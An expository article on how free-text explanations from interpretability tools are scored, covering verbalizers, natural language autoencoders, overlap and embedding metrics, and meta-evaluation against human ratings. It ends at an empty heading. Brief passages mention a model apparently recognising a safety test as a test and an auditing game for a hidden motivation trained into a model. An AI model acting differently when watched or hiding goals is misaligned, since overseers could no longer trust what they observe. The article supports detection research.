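# Scoring free-text explanations produced by interpretability tools

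## What the tools write and what a score should measure

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network has learned and why it produces the outputs it does. Many interpretability methods produce numbers, graphs or word lists that a specialist must interpret. Some tools produce prose, which may be a phrase for what one part of the model responds to, a paragraph about the model's internal state at one moment, or an answer to a question about that state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists explaining internal states in natural language alongside older pursuits such as tracing circuits. Because these explanations are hard to check, even though they are easy to read, researchers have devised scores for them, which don't all measure the same thing.

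The target model is the language model being studied. It splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a list of numbers called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 entries. The network's individual units, called neurons, seldom have one clear meaning, because the same neuron often responds to unrelated kinds of text. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that are active on some inputs and not on others. A feature's strength at a token is the inner product of the activation with that direction.

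Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to copy activations from its input to its output. Its encoder turns the activation into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the few entries that remain. The autoencoders that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) studied in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* had as many as 131,000 entries, with fewer than 60 non-zero at once. Each entry is a feature without a name, so somebody has to label it after training. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training rewards accurate copying, whether or not a person can make sense of the features.

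### Three kinds of tool

In auto-interpretability, a language model labels a neuron or feature. It is given text passages marked to show where the neuron or feature is active, and it writes a short description. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model. Paulo and colleagues show their explainer model 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens emphasised and their activation strengths listed. For one feature, the passages included "will return to", "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and the label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". Such a label is meant to hold for any text.

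An activation verbalizer takes a single activation vector as input and describes it. The earliest versions need no training. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) gives the model a prompt such as "[X] Please repeat the previous message", replaces the internal vector at the placeholder X with the activation to be interpreted, and lets the model continue writing. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) generalises this procedure so that the prompt, the layer and even the model that does the reading can vary. One example uses activations from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" at successive layers of the model Vicuna 13B. The output was "Country in the United Kingdom" for layers 1 and 2, a description of a title held by queens for layer 4, and a description of Diana herself, with her dates, for layer 6.

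Later verbalizers are trained for the task. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, which trains a model on activations paired with questions and known answers. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) widened the range of training tasks to get a general question-answerer. An activation oracle receives one or more activations and a question, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and returns an answer, such as "Formal and professional". In a harder test, the oracle had to name a secret word from the activations of a target model that had learned to hint at the word without stating it. The oracle was right 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026),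 pairs a verbalizer with a second model that rebuilds the activation from the verbalizer's text. The verbalizer gets no question and writes four or five short passages on whatever it picks out.

Self-explaining models take in a question about their own features, computations or behaviour. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, train models on three sorts of question:

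- Which inputs activate a given feature? For one that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a suitable answer is "city names".
- What would the model output if an activation from "Rome is the capital of" replaced the corresponding one in "Paris is the capital of"?
- Would the answer change if a piece of the prompt, such as "Hint: B", were missing?

For the last two, the researchers can run the experiment and compare the result with the explanation. "Self" is used loosely here, since the explainer is a fine-tuned copy of the target, which stays unchanged. The kinds also overlap, because the model that answers the "city names" question receives the feature as a vector, much as a verbalizer would. A model that justifies its own answer when a user asks for reasons also belongs to this group, even though it has had no training for the purpose.

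### Why the text is hard to score

Many wordings can correctly describe the same feature. "City names", "names of large cities" and "urban places around the world" all fit the feature above, although they share few words and differ in breadth. Which is best depends on whether the feature is also active on "Swindon", which the three examples don't show.

There is also no reference answer to compare an explanation with, because nobody can read an activation and write one, as a translator can with a text. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), acknowledges that an explanation's accuracy therefore can't be checked directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when NLA explanations suggested that a model had recognised a safety test as a test. They write that the model's belief is unobservable, so they altered the prompts in ways that should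 strengthen or weaken the belief and checked whether the explanations shifted accordingly. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises a further problem with self-explanations. The same model can give different answers to the same input on different runs, and explain them differently, so a verdict on one run establishes little.

An explanation can be plausible but false. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation sounds to a reader. Faithfulness, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines it, is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning process. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the two differ. The source text reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The NLA's explanation correctly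 says that the passage reveals somebody's full name, but it gives the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. Fluent claims like these, which are untrue of what they describe, are called confabulations. Here the three names contradict one another, which at least warns the reader, but a single invented name would have given no warning.

Researchers define faithfulness differently. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) applies the word to single claims that are true of the activation and that the reconstruction depends on, and explicitly excludes the model's later computation. Šekrst and Geld define it in terms of that later computation. They call an explanation faithful when the role it gives to a state is the role the state actually plays in producing the output. Here the word covers agreement with either what the model represents or what it computes,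 and it matters which of the two a score tests.

### Four things a score might measure

One explanation from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows the differences. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and applied an NLA to the activation at the line break. The explanation described a comic verse about an animal and gave "Because he was a greedy rabbit" as a likely next line. It also quoted "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer" as if it were from the prompt. The model then completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

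Claims about the input text are the easiest to check, since anyone with the prompt can compare the two. The prompt contains the verse and the carrot but no white jacket. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured confabulation this way, and they note that their results cover only claims about the input and that claims about the model's reasoning remain untested.

Whether an explanation is true of the activation is a separate question from whether it is true of the prompt. "Rabbit" does not occur in the prompt, so a comparison with the prompt would count it as unsupported, yet it is the most interesting word in the explanation. "Carrot" does occur in the prompt, but the activation at the line break may not have kept it. Dingeto calls this loss a storage gap, and contrasts it with a readout gap, where the activation holds the content but the verbalizer fails to convey it. To tell the two apart,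 researchers fit a probe, which is a simple classifier, to the activations. In one of Dingeto's synthetic scenarios, a probe recovered certain details 55–72% of the time, while the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15–26% of the time.

A verbalizer can also add content that was not in the activation. If SelfIE returns "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have represented only the mountain, and the model may have added the rest by continuing its own sentence. Chen and colleagues therefore compute a relevancy score for each output word *tᵢ* by taking its probability with the activation *h* in place and subtracting its probability without *h*, given the same prompt *I* and the same preceding words.

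$$\text{relevancy}(t_i) = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

If "attraction" has probability 0.72 with the activation and 0.70 without it, the word owes almost nothing to the activation.

An explanation is true about the computation if the content it describes does what the explanation implies. An activation could hold "rabbit" only as an association with carrots, with no effect on the rhyme. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. They turned the original and edited explanations back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation at the line break. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the intervention worked only about half the time. This is fair evidence that the rabbit content matters for the rhyme, but weak evidence for any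 detailed account of how the model plans.

Feature labels have the same weakness. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the label "full stops" fits both. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) therefore tests separately whether the neuron is active on all and only the texts that refer to the concept, and whether it carries the concept's causal effect. Šekrst and Geld locate the problem inside a single sentence. Suppose an explanation describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state, which would be just as easy to pick out if the purpose given in the second part were wrong.

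The last of the four properties is usefulness to a reader, which an explanation can have even when much of it is false. The rabbit explanation helps someone guess the rhyme despite the false detail about a white jacket. In Anthropic's auditing game, an investigator has to discover a hidden motivation that researchers trained into a model. Without access to the training data, automated investigators succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. An explanation can also be true but useless. Lek and colleagues consider the sentences "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". An explanation that mentions only the lending of a book is true of both, so a reader can't learn from it who lent the book.

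How useful an explanation is also depends on what information the reader already has. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all their tests of what explanations reveal. Uplift, the improvement over the same reader without the explanation, is therefore smaller for a reader who can see the prompt. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) uses tasks closer to an auditor's work, such as determining whether a hint misled the model or catching a fabrication that the model did not mention.

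### The statistics

Most of the scores measure agreement, either between two lists of numbers or between a set of predictions and the right answers.

Suppose that a feature's true activations on four tokens are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and that a model working only from the label predicts 1, 3, 2 and 6. Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs lie to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}} = \frac{25}{\sqrt{50 \times 14}} \approx 0.94$$

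The correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. It does not depend on units, so predictions on a scale of 0 to 10 can be compared with activations on any scale. Large values dominate it, and the last token alone contributes 18 of the 25 in the numerator.

Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks. For four tokens with true ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and predicted ranks 1, 3, 2, 4, it is 0.8. Kendall correlation is the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. The four tokens make six pairs, with five in the right order and one in the wrong order, so the value is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Both measures suit human ratings, where the order of the ratings means more than the distances between them.

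Suppose a model uses a feature's label to make a yes-or-no prediction for each of 100 passages, 10 of which activate the feature. It predicts that 12 passages are active, and 8 of them are. Precision is the share of its picks that are right, 8/12 or 0.67. Recall is the share of the active passages that it found, 8/10 or 0.80. Plain accuracy is 94%, but answering "inactive" every time would score 90% because most passages are inactive. Balanced accuracy removes that advantage by averaging the success rates on the active passages (8/10) and the inactive ones (86/90). The model scores 0.88 on this measure, while answering "inactive" every time scores 0.50.

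When the model returns a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no, researchers often use the area under the ROC curve (AUC or AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two active passages score 0.9 and 0.4 and three inactive ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the active passage scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.83. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same idea to whole explanations by comparing the score of the true account of an activation with the scores of eight rivals. A true account that scores higher than six of the eight gets 0.75.

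## Comparing an explanation with a reference text

Researchers in machine translation and summarization have long scored a system's text (the candidate) by its similarity to a text that a person wrote for the same input (the reference). The same procedure works for explanations when a reference is available, such as an existing label for a feature or a person's reasons for an answer. It takes little computation and does not require access to the target model.

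Suppose a feature is active on "Paris", "Nairobi" and "Lima", and its reference label is "names of capital cities". One tool labels it "names of capital letters", which is wrong. Another labels it "places where national governments sit", which is nearly right, though it would include The Hague and exclude Amsterdam. A good metric should score the second label far above the first.

### Metrics that count shared words

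BLEU, which translation researchers introduced in 2002, counts n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words. For each *n*, the precision *pₙ* is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram counts only as often as it occurs in the reference, so "cities cities cities cities" gets credit for one word in four. BLEU is the geometric mean of these precisions, usually for *n* from 1 to 4, multiplied by a brevity penalty BP:

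$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1-r/c}\right)$$

Here *c* is the length of the candidate and *r* is the length of the reference. Without the penalty, a candidate could have perfect precision with only one or two words that are likely to appear in the reference.

"Names of capital letters" shares three of its four words, two of its three word pairs and one of its two triples with the reference. With *N* = 3, its BLEU is the cube root of 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 0.63. With the usual *N* = 4 it is 0, because the only run of four words doesn't match and a single zero makes the product zero. Some software adds a small amount to the counts to avoid this. The one-word label "cities" is true but too broad. It has perfect single-word precision and a brevity penalty of *e*⁻³, so its BLEU with *N* = 1 is 0.05. The nearly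 right label shares no words with the reference, so it scores 0 for every *N*.

ROUGE comes from summarization, where an omission is as serious as an addition. ROUGE-N was originally a recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate contains. Many studies now report the F1 score, which combines recall *R* with precision *P*:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The wrong label, "names of capital letters", has a precision and recall of 3/4 on single words, so its ROUGE-1 is 0.75. The nearly right label, "places where national governments sit", has a ROUGE-1 of 0. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. It gives the same scores, because that sequence is "names of capital" for the wrong label and empty for the nearly right one.

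METEOR also accepts matches between word stems and between listed synonyms, so "city" can match "cities". In its original form, it weights recall nine times as heavily as precision and subtracts a penalty for scattered matches. If *m* words match and they fall into *k* unbroken chunks, the score is

$$\text{METEOR} = \frac{10PR}{R+9P}\left(1-0.5\left(\frac{k}{m}\right)^3\right)$$

The wrong label has three matches in one chunk and scores 0.74. The nearly right label still scores 0, because "places" is not a synonym of "cities" and "national" is not a synonym of "capital".

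### Metrics that compare meanings

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. The language model BERT turns each token in both texts into a vector, called an embedding, that depends on the surrounding words. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, and it is 1 when they point the same way. To compute recall, BERTScore pairs each reference token with the most similar candidate token and averages the similarities. To compute precision, it pairs each candidate token with the most similar reference token and averages those similarities. The usual score is the F1 of precision and recall.

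$$R = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max_{y\in Y}\cos(x,y), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\max_{x\in X}\cos(x,y)$$

"Places" can now get partial credit for "cities", and "national" for "capital". But the wrong label may still score higher than the nearly right one. Suppose the reference's four tokens match tokens in "names of capital letters" with similarities 0.95, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and tokens in the nearly right label with similarities 0.50, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. Recall is then 0.83 for the wrong label and 0.58 for the nearly right one. The vector for "capital" changes when "letters" follows it, but the wrong label still shares three of its four words with the reference.

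A simpler approach gives each text a single vector and takes the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Sentence-BERT, a common choice, is trained on pairs of sentences so that sentences with similar meanings have nearby vectors. *Unsupervised Explanation Generation via Correct Instantiations* (2022) adds this similarity and BERTScore to its evaluation on the grounds that BLEU is "too harsh" for explanations.

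Trained metrics learn the score itself. BLEURT's developers started from BERT and trained it on Wikipedia sentences paired with randomly altered copies, using BLEU and ROUGE among the training signals. They then trained it to predict the ratings that people had given to translations. Its scores have no natural zero and can be negative, so they are useful mainly for comparisons. COMET, another metric trained on translation ratings, reads the source sentence as well as the candidate and the reference. It computes vectors *s*, *h* and *r* for the three texts and passes the following combination to a small network that outputs the score, where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry:

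$$[\,h;\; r;\; h\odot s;\; h\odot r;\; |h-s|;\; |h-r|\,]$$

COMET is poorly suited to scoring explanations because it takes a source sentence as input, and an activation has none. Using the prompt as the source would not solve this, because a description of a model's internal state is not a translation of the prompt.

All of these metrics handle paraphrase better than word counts do. They have more trouble with small changes that reverse or spoil the meaning. For example, the reference might be "active in questions about money" and the candidate "not active in questions about money". If the five shared tokens match perfectly and the best match for "not" has similarity 0.4, recall is 1, precision is 0.9 and BERTScore is 0.95. For the sentences "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", ROUGE-1 is 1. An embedding reflects word order to some extent, but the two sentences share a topic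 and vocabulary, so their vectors will usually be close.

Labels that are too broad or too narrow are even harder to detect. If the reference is "names of capital cities", the label "names of cities" is too broad and wrongly predicts activity on "Sydney", while "names of European capital cities" is too narrow and wrongly predicts no activity on "Nairobi". Both labels closely resemble the reference, and because cosine similarity is symmetric, it can't distinguish the two kinds of error. BERTScore gives some indication if recall and precision are reported separately, because a missing word lowers recall and an extra word lowers precision.

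These failures have led some researchers to abandon the metrics. *From Issues to Insights* (2026), which generates explanations from software projects' issue reports, rejected BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR, BERTScore and cosine similarity and used a language model as the judge instead. The metrics marked down valid paraphrases but failed to detect a file limit of "500MB" where the correct figure was "50MB". *Rank, Don't Generate* (2026), on explanations for product recommendations, notes that semantic metrics tolerate paraphrase better than lexical ones, but that high similarity doesn't guarantee that the text agrees with the evidence.

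A BERTScore is also hard to interpret without other scores to compare it with. *What Comes Next?* (2026) used both BERTScore and language-model judges to score 32 configurations of story-generating systems. The BERTScores, multiplied by ten, ran only from 8.02 to 9.08, while the judges' grades ran from 3.30 to 9.39. A raw BERTScore of 0.85 would therefore have been ordinary in that set. The two methods ranked the configurations fairly similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.70.

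### Tests on explanations

The most direct way to test a metric is to correlate its scores with people's ratings of the same texts. *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021) did this with explanations written by people. The researchers showed 85 participants three diagrams of causes and effects, such as a burglary or an earthquake setting off an alarm, and asked them to describe each one. Other participants rated a selection of the descriptions from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. The researchers dropped the descriptions on which raters disagreed most, which left 142. They used descriptions with top marks on both scales as references.

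Two descriptions of the third diagram show that ROUGE-1 and BERTScore can fail to identify the better explanation. The first begins "Cost is dictated by the harvest", explains the role of subsidies and got 7 for both informativeness and clarity. The second reads "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??" and got 2 for informativeness and 1.5 for clarity. ROUGE-1 is 0.25 for the first and 0.36 for the second, which uses more of the reference's words. BERTScore is 0.20 for both. Of the three metrics, only BLEURT ranks them correctly, with 0.51 for the first and 0.30 for the second.

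The larger study from the same year, *e-ViL* (2021), tested explanations from models that answer questions about images. It took 300 explanations from each of four models on each of three datasets. Three annotators rated each explanation. They first answered the question themselves, then said whether the explanation justified the answer. A "yes" scored 1, a "weak yes" 2/3, a "weak no" 1/3 and a "no" 0. The researchers removed 34 explanations because all three annotators had answered the question wrongly, leaving 3,566.

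The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings. VQA-X has fairly simple questions about photographs, while VCR has questions about film scenes that require common sense to answer.

| Metric | Clinciu and colleagues, informativeness | *e-ViL*, all three datasets | VQA-X only | VCR only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.31 | 0.222 | 0.396 | 0.032 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.13 | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.038 |
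| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.238 | 0.399 | 0.050 |
| METEOR | 0.09 | 0.288 | 0.438 | 0.113 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.138 |
| BLEURT | 0.39 | 0.248 | 0.338 | 0.128 |

The highest overall correlation with human ratings in *e-ViL* is 0.293, for BERTScore, so the metric's ranking and the human ranking share less than a tenth of their variance. On VCR, the correlations for BLEU and ROUGE were not statistically significant. *e-ViL* suggests that explanations in VCR are more complex and speculative, which allows more of them to be correct. It illustrates the problem with the question "Is the girl happy?" and the answer "Yes". One good explanation is that she has a big smile, and another is that her team has just scored. These are different reasons, so even a metric that measured similarity of meaning perfectly would give one a lower score if the other were the reference. In the original wording,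 the two explanations share only the words "because", "her" and "a", which gives a ROUGE-1 of 0.38.

Clinciu and colleagues conclude that metrics based on embeddings work better than word counts. Their figures support this only weakly, because with 142 texts each correlation has a standard error of about 0.08, the same size as BLEURT's lead over BLEU-1. METEOR came last in their study and second in *e-ViL*. *BEAMetrics* (2021), which tested metrics on many kinds of generated text, found almost no difference on ratings of correctness. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, BLEURT averaged 14.3, ROUGE-1 and METEOR 14.2, and BLEU 12.0. *Chain of Explanation* (2022), which studied explanations of why a post is hateful, again found higher correlations for BLEURT and BERTScore than for the word counts.

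A metric can fail to identify the better of two systems even when its scores are averaged over many texts, although averaging tends to cancel out errors on single explanations. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (Schuff, Yang and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence of this. Seven models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explained their decisions. (Some of them use a store of everyday knowledge called COMET, which is unrelated to the translation metric.) Crowdworkers rated the models' explanations on 100 sentence pairs, giving 500 ratings per model on each question. The models differed by as much as 0.31 of BLEURT and 10.17 points of BLEU, a BLEU gap that many papers would present as a clear improvement, but the models with these largest gaps did not differ significantly in any of the human ratings. The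 raters did distinguish a few pairs of models on the correctness of explanations, but none of those pairs included the model with the highest automatic scores. A study of this size could miss a small difference in quality.

The explanations in these tests were justifications of answers, and they came from models that are now old. Recent evidence is thinner and mixed. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German, compared metrics with the grades that people gave to 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written them. Pearson correlations were 0.70 for BLEU, 0.68 for ROUGE and 0.72 for METEOR, but only 0.32 for the similarity of sentence embeddings. Correcting for length weakened the correlations but did not eliminate them. One likely reason the word-overlap metrics did better is that a legal solution has to use particular terms, so a paraphrase may really be worse. Another,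 which *BenGER* points out, is that the graders worked from a rubric based on the same reference solution. A free description of an activation has neither fixed terminology nor an agreed solution, so its scores are more likely to resemble those on VCR.

The metrics are still in use. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) scores explanations with BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore, a language-model judge, and MAUVE, which compares the distributions of two collections of text. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) uses BARTScore, which measures how probable one text is under the language model BART when the other text is its input. The paper computes this in both directions between the explanation and a human reference, and treats the result as a measure of plausibility. "Plausibility" is a careful description, because a high score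 means that the model gave the kind of reasons a person gives, whether or not those reasons affected its answer.

### Answers of one word

Short answers from verbalizers allow a much simpler comparison. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) asks the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle usually replies with a fixed sentence in which only the secret word varies. The reply counts as a hit if the correct word occurs anywhere in it, ignoring case.

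This rule accepts "books" for "book" and "leafy" for "leaf". It rejects "banner" for "flag" and "foliage" for "leaf", although both answers are close to the right concept. The study therefore also reports a measure of semantic recovery, and the probability and rank that the oracle gave to the correct word. Substring matching can also accept wrong answers, since "education" contains "cat" and the reply "the word is not flag" contains "flag".

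Matching whole words avoids accidental matches inside longer words like "education", but a common word can still appear by chance. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to describe how a fine-tuned model's activations differ from those of the original model. Each fine-tuned model has one correct word, and the description counts as a hit if any of four samples contains it. As a control, the researchers also counted how often each word appeared in the descriptions of models for which it was wrong. Most words rarely did, but "book" appeared in 40% of those descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. "Song" had the same problem. These false positives help explain why the NLA had seemed so successful on those two words.

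Taking four samples makes such accidents more likely. If each sample independently has a 12% chance of mentioning "book" for no good reason, the chance that at least one of the four does is 1 − 0.88⁴, or 40%. A 60% hit rate for "book" would therefore be only 20 points above what the NLA produces for the wrong models. The same hit rate for a word with no false positives would be strong evidence, but the two results would look identical without the control.

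### The quality of the reference

A researcher who plants a secret word knows that the reference is correct, but references that people or models write are less certain to be correct. Annotators in *e-ViL* rated the datasets' own human-written explanations without knowing which ones they were, and answered "no" or "weak no" for 8.6% of them on VQA-X, 12.1% on VCR and 17.2% on the third dataset. In the study by Schuff and colleagues, the human-written references ranked in the lower half on all four rating questions. Scoring a model's explanation by its similarity to a mediocre reference makes little sense when the model can write a better one.

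People also disagree about what a good reference is. In *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), annotators ranked explanations of fact-checking verdicts. They preferred the output of a model with lower ROUGE scores, and they disagreed most about the official explanations, which served as the references. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021) argue in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* that if human explanations of a task differ greatly from one another, a model that learns from them can't reasonably be expected to do better.

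Even an excellent human reference may not describe how the model reached its answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) quotes a definition by Oana-Maria Camburu that distinguishes a faithful explanation from a correct argument for the answer. For example, a person explaining why an image shows surfing describes the wave and the board, but the model may have reached the same answer from the wording of the question. Its faithful explanation would then differ from the reference and score lower on every metric in this section.

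Feature labels avoid that problem, because they are supposed to describe the model. Their weakness is that a language model usually wrote them. Li and colleagues trained their explainers on auto-interpretability labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the features of language models, and then used the labels of 1,550 other features as references. A language-model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rated the similarity of each pair of labels from 1 to 5. In the judge's instructions, "mentions of jazz musicians and concerts" against "references to music" is an example of a 4, and "mentions of dogs and cats" against "references to farm animals" is an example of a 2. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.25.

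A second measure, the simulation score, tests how well each label predicts the feature's activity. A separate model reads only the label and predicts the feature's activations on a set of texts, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. The table gives both measures, multiplied by 100, for features of Llama-3.1-8B. "Nearest neighbour" is a baseline that copies the label of the most similar feature in the training data.

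| Source of the label | Similarity to the Neuronpedia label | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 |
| Trained Llama-3.1-70B, aligned input | 74.1 | 45.2 |
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| SelfIE, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| The Neuronpedia labels themselves | 100 | 43.3 |

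The trained Llama-3.1-8B loses about 24 points because its labels differ from Neuronpedia's, yet its labels predict activations slightly better than Neuronpedia's, scoring 45.1 against 43.3. The margin is small, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, but the model making the predictions was trained on Neuronpedia labels, which should, if anything, have given Neuronpedia's labels an advantage. An explainer can outperform its training data if the errors in the labels are partly random, because training on many thousands of labels averages out some of those errors.

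The two measures also rank the explainers differently. The nearest-neighbour baseline scores 18 points higher than SelfIE on similarity but lower on simulation. Its copied labels come from the same source as the references, so they probably share a style and phrases with them, even when they belong to the wrong feature. SelfIE involves no training, so it has not learned that style. Among the trained explainers, the instruction-tuned Llama has the highest similarity but a lower simulation score than the plain version.

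Li and colleagues then read 100 of the explainer's labels that the judge had scored 0. They traced 43.5% of these failures to a poor reference and 11% to a mistake by the judge. Another 18% involved features that are active too rarely to provide much evidence for a label, and only about 27% were errors by the explainer. In one case, the feature was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not", but the reference label from Neuronpedia was "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". The explainer correctly wrote "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts", and the judge scored it 0.

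The low scores therefore understate how good the explainer is. The high scores may overstate it, but the researchers checked only labels with a score of 0. An explainer that learns from Neuronpedia labels can also learn their systematic errors, such as calling features technical when they are not, and it gets the top score wherever it repeats a mistake in the reference.

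## Testing a metric against human judgement

Figures such as BERTScore's correlation of 0.293 with human ratings come from meta-evaluation, which tests the metric itself. Researchers collect texts from several systems, ask people to rate them, run the metric on the same texts and measure how closely the two sets of scores agree. Translation researchers have done this every year since 2008 at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). They have learned that the result depends heavily on the choice of raters, texts and measure of agreement.

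### Single texts and whole systems

Researchers can measure a metric's agreement with human judgement at two levels. At the system level, they average each system's scores over a test set and check whether the metric ranks the systems as people do. At the segment level, they compare the metric's scores with human scores for individual sentences or paragraphs.

A metric can be accurate for whole systems but inaccurate for individual segments because averaging cancels random errors. Suppose system A is truly 4 points better than system B on a 100-point scale, and the metric's error on any one translation has a standard deviation of 20 points. On a single sentence, the metric scores A higher only 56% of the time. Averaged over 400 sentences with independent errors, it scores A higher 99.8% of the time.

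Averaging does not help when the metric makes the same error on every sentence from a system. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn found a case of this in 2006, in an evaluation of Arabic–English translation where the system that people ranked first came sixth in BLEU. They also showed that cutting a translation at points that don't split a matching word pair, then shuffling the pieces, does not lower its BLEU score. According to *BEAMetrics*, they concluded that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a real improvement.

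In 2018, Ehud Reiter reviewed 34 papers that reported 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgements. He concluded that the evidence supported using BLEU as a diagnostic for translation systems during development, but not to score individual texts or to evaluate text from other kinds of systems.

### How one bad system inflates a correlation

System-level tests have few data points, often 10 to 20, so one unusual system can dominate the result. Here are five invented systems with their average scores from people and from a metric.

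| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 61 |
| B | 82 | 63 |
| C | 84 | 60 |
| D | 86 | 62 |
| E | 20 | 30 |

For systems A to D, the Pearson correlation between the metric and human scores is exactly 0, so the metric doesn't help to choose among them. Adding system E raises the correlation to 0.99, but only because the metric separates E from the rest, and E is obviously terrible even without the metric.

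Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn showed in 2020 that this was happening in WMT's own data. When they removed systems whose human scores lay far from the median, some high correlations fell sharply. According to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), the field then moved towards pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric puts in the same order as people do. In the example, the metric orders three of the six pairs among A to D correctly, which is no better than chance. With E included, it orders seven of ten correctly. The outlier still raises the score, but an accuracy of 0.70 makes the metric look much less reliable than a correlation of 0.99 does.

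Pairwise accuracy treats a hair's breadth and a huge gap alike. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the strength of the evidence for each difference. For every pair of systems *i* and *j*, researchers run a one-sided significance test on the human scores and another on the metric's scores. They then compare the two *p*-values:

$$\text{SPA} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\left|p^{\text{human}}_{ij}-p^{\text{metric}}_{ij}\right|\right)$$

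If people clearly prefer one system (*p* = 0.02) and the metric barely does (*p* = 0.40), soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) gives the metric 0.62 for that pair instead of full credit. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, computed both SPA and plain pairwise accuracy and got very similar values. However, SPA separated the metrics into 20 statistically distinct groups, compared with only 10 for plain pairwise accuracy.

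### How much data a correlation needs

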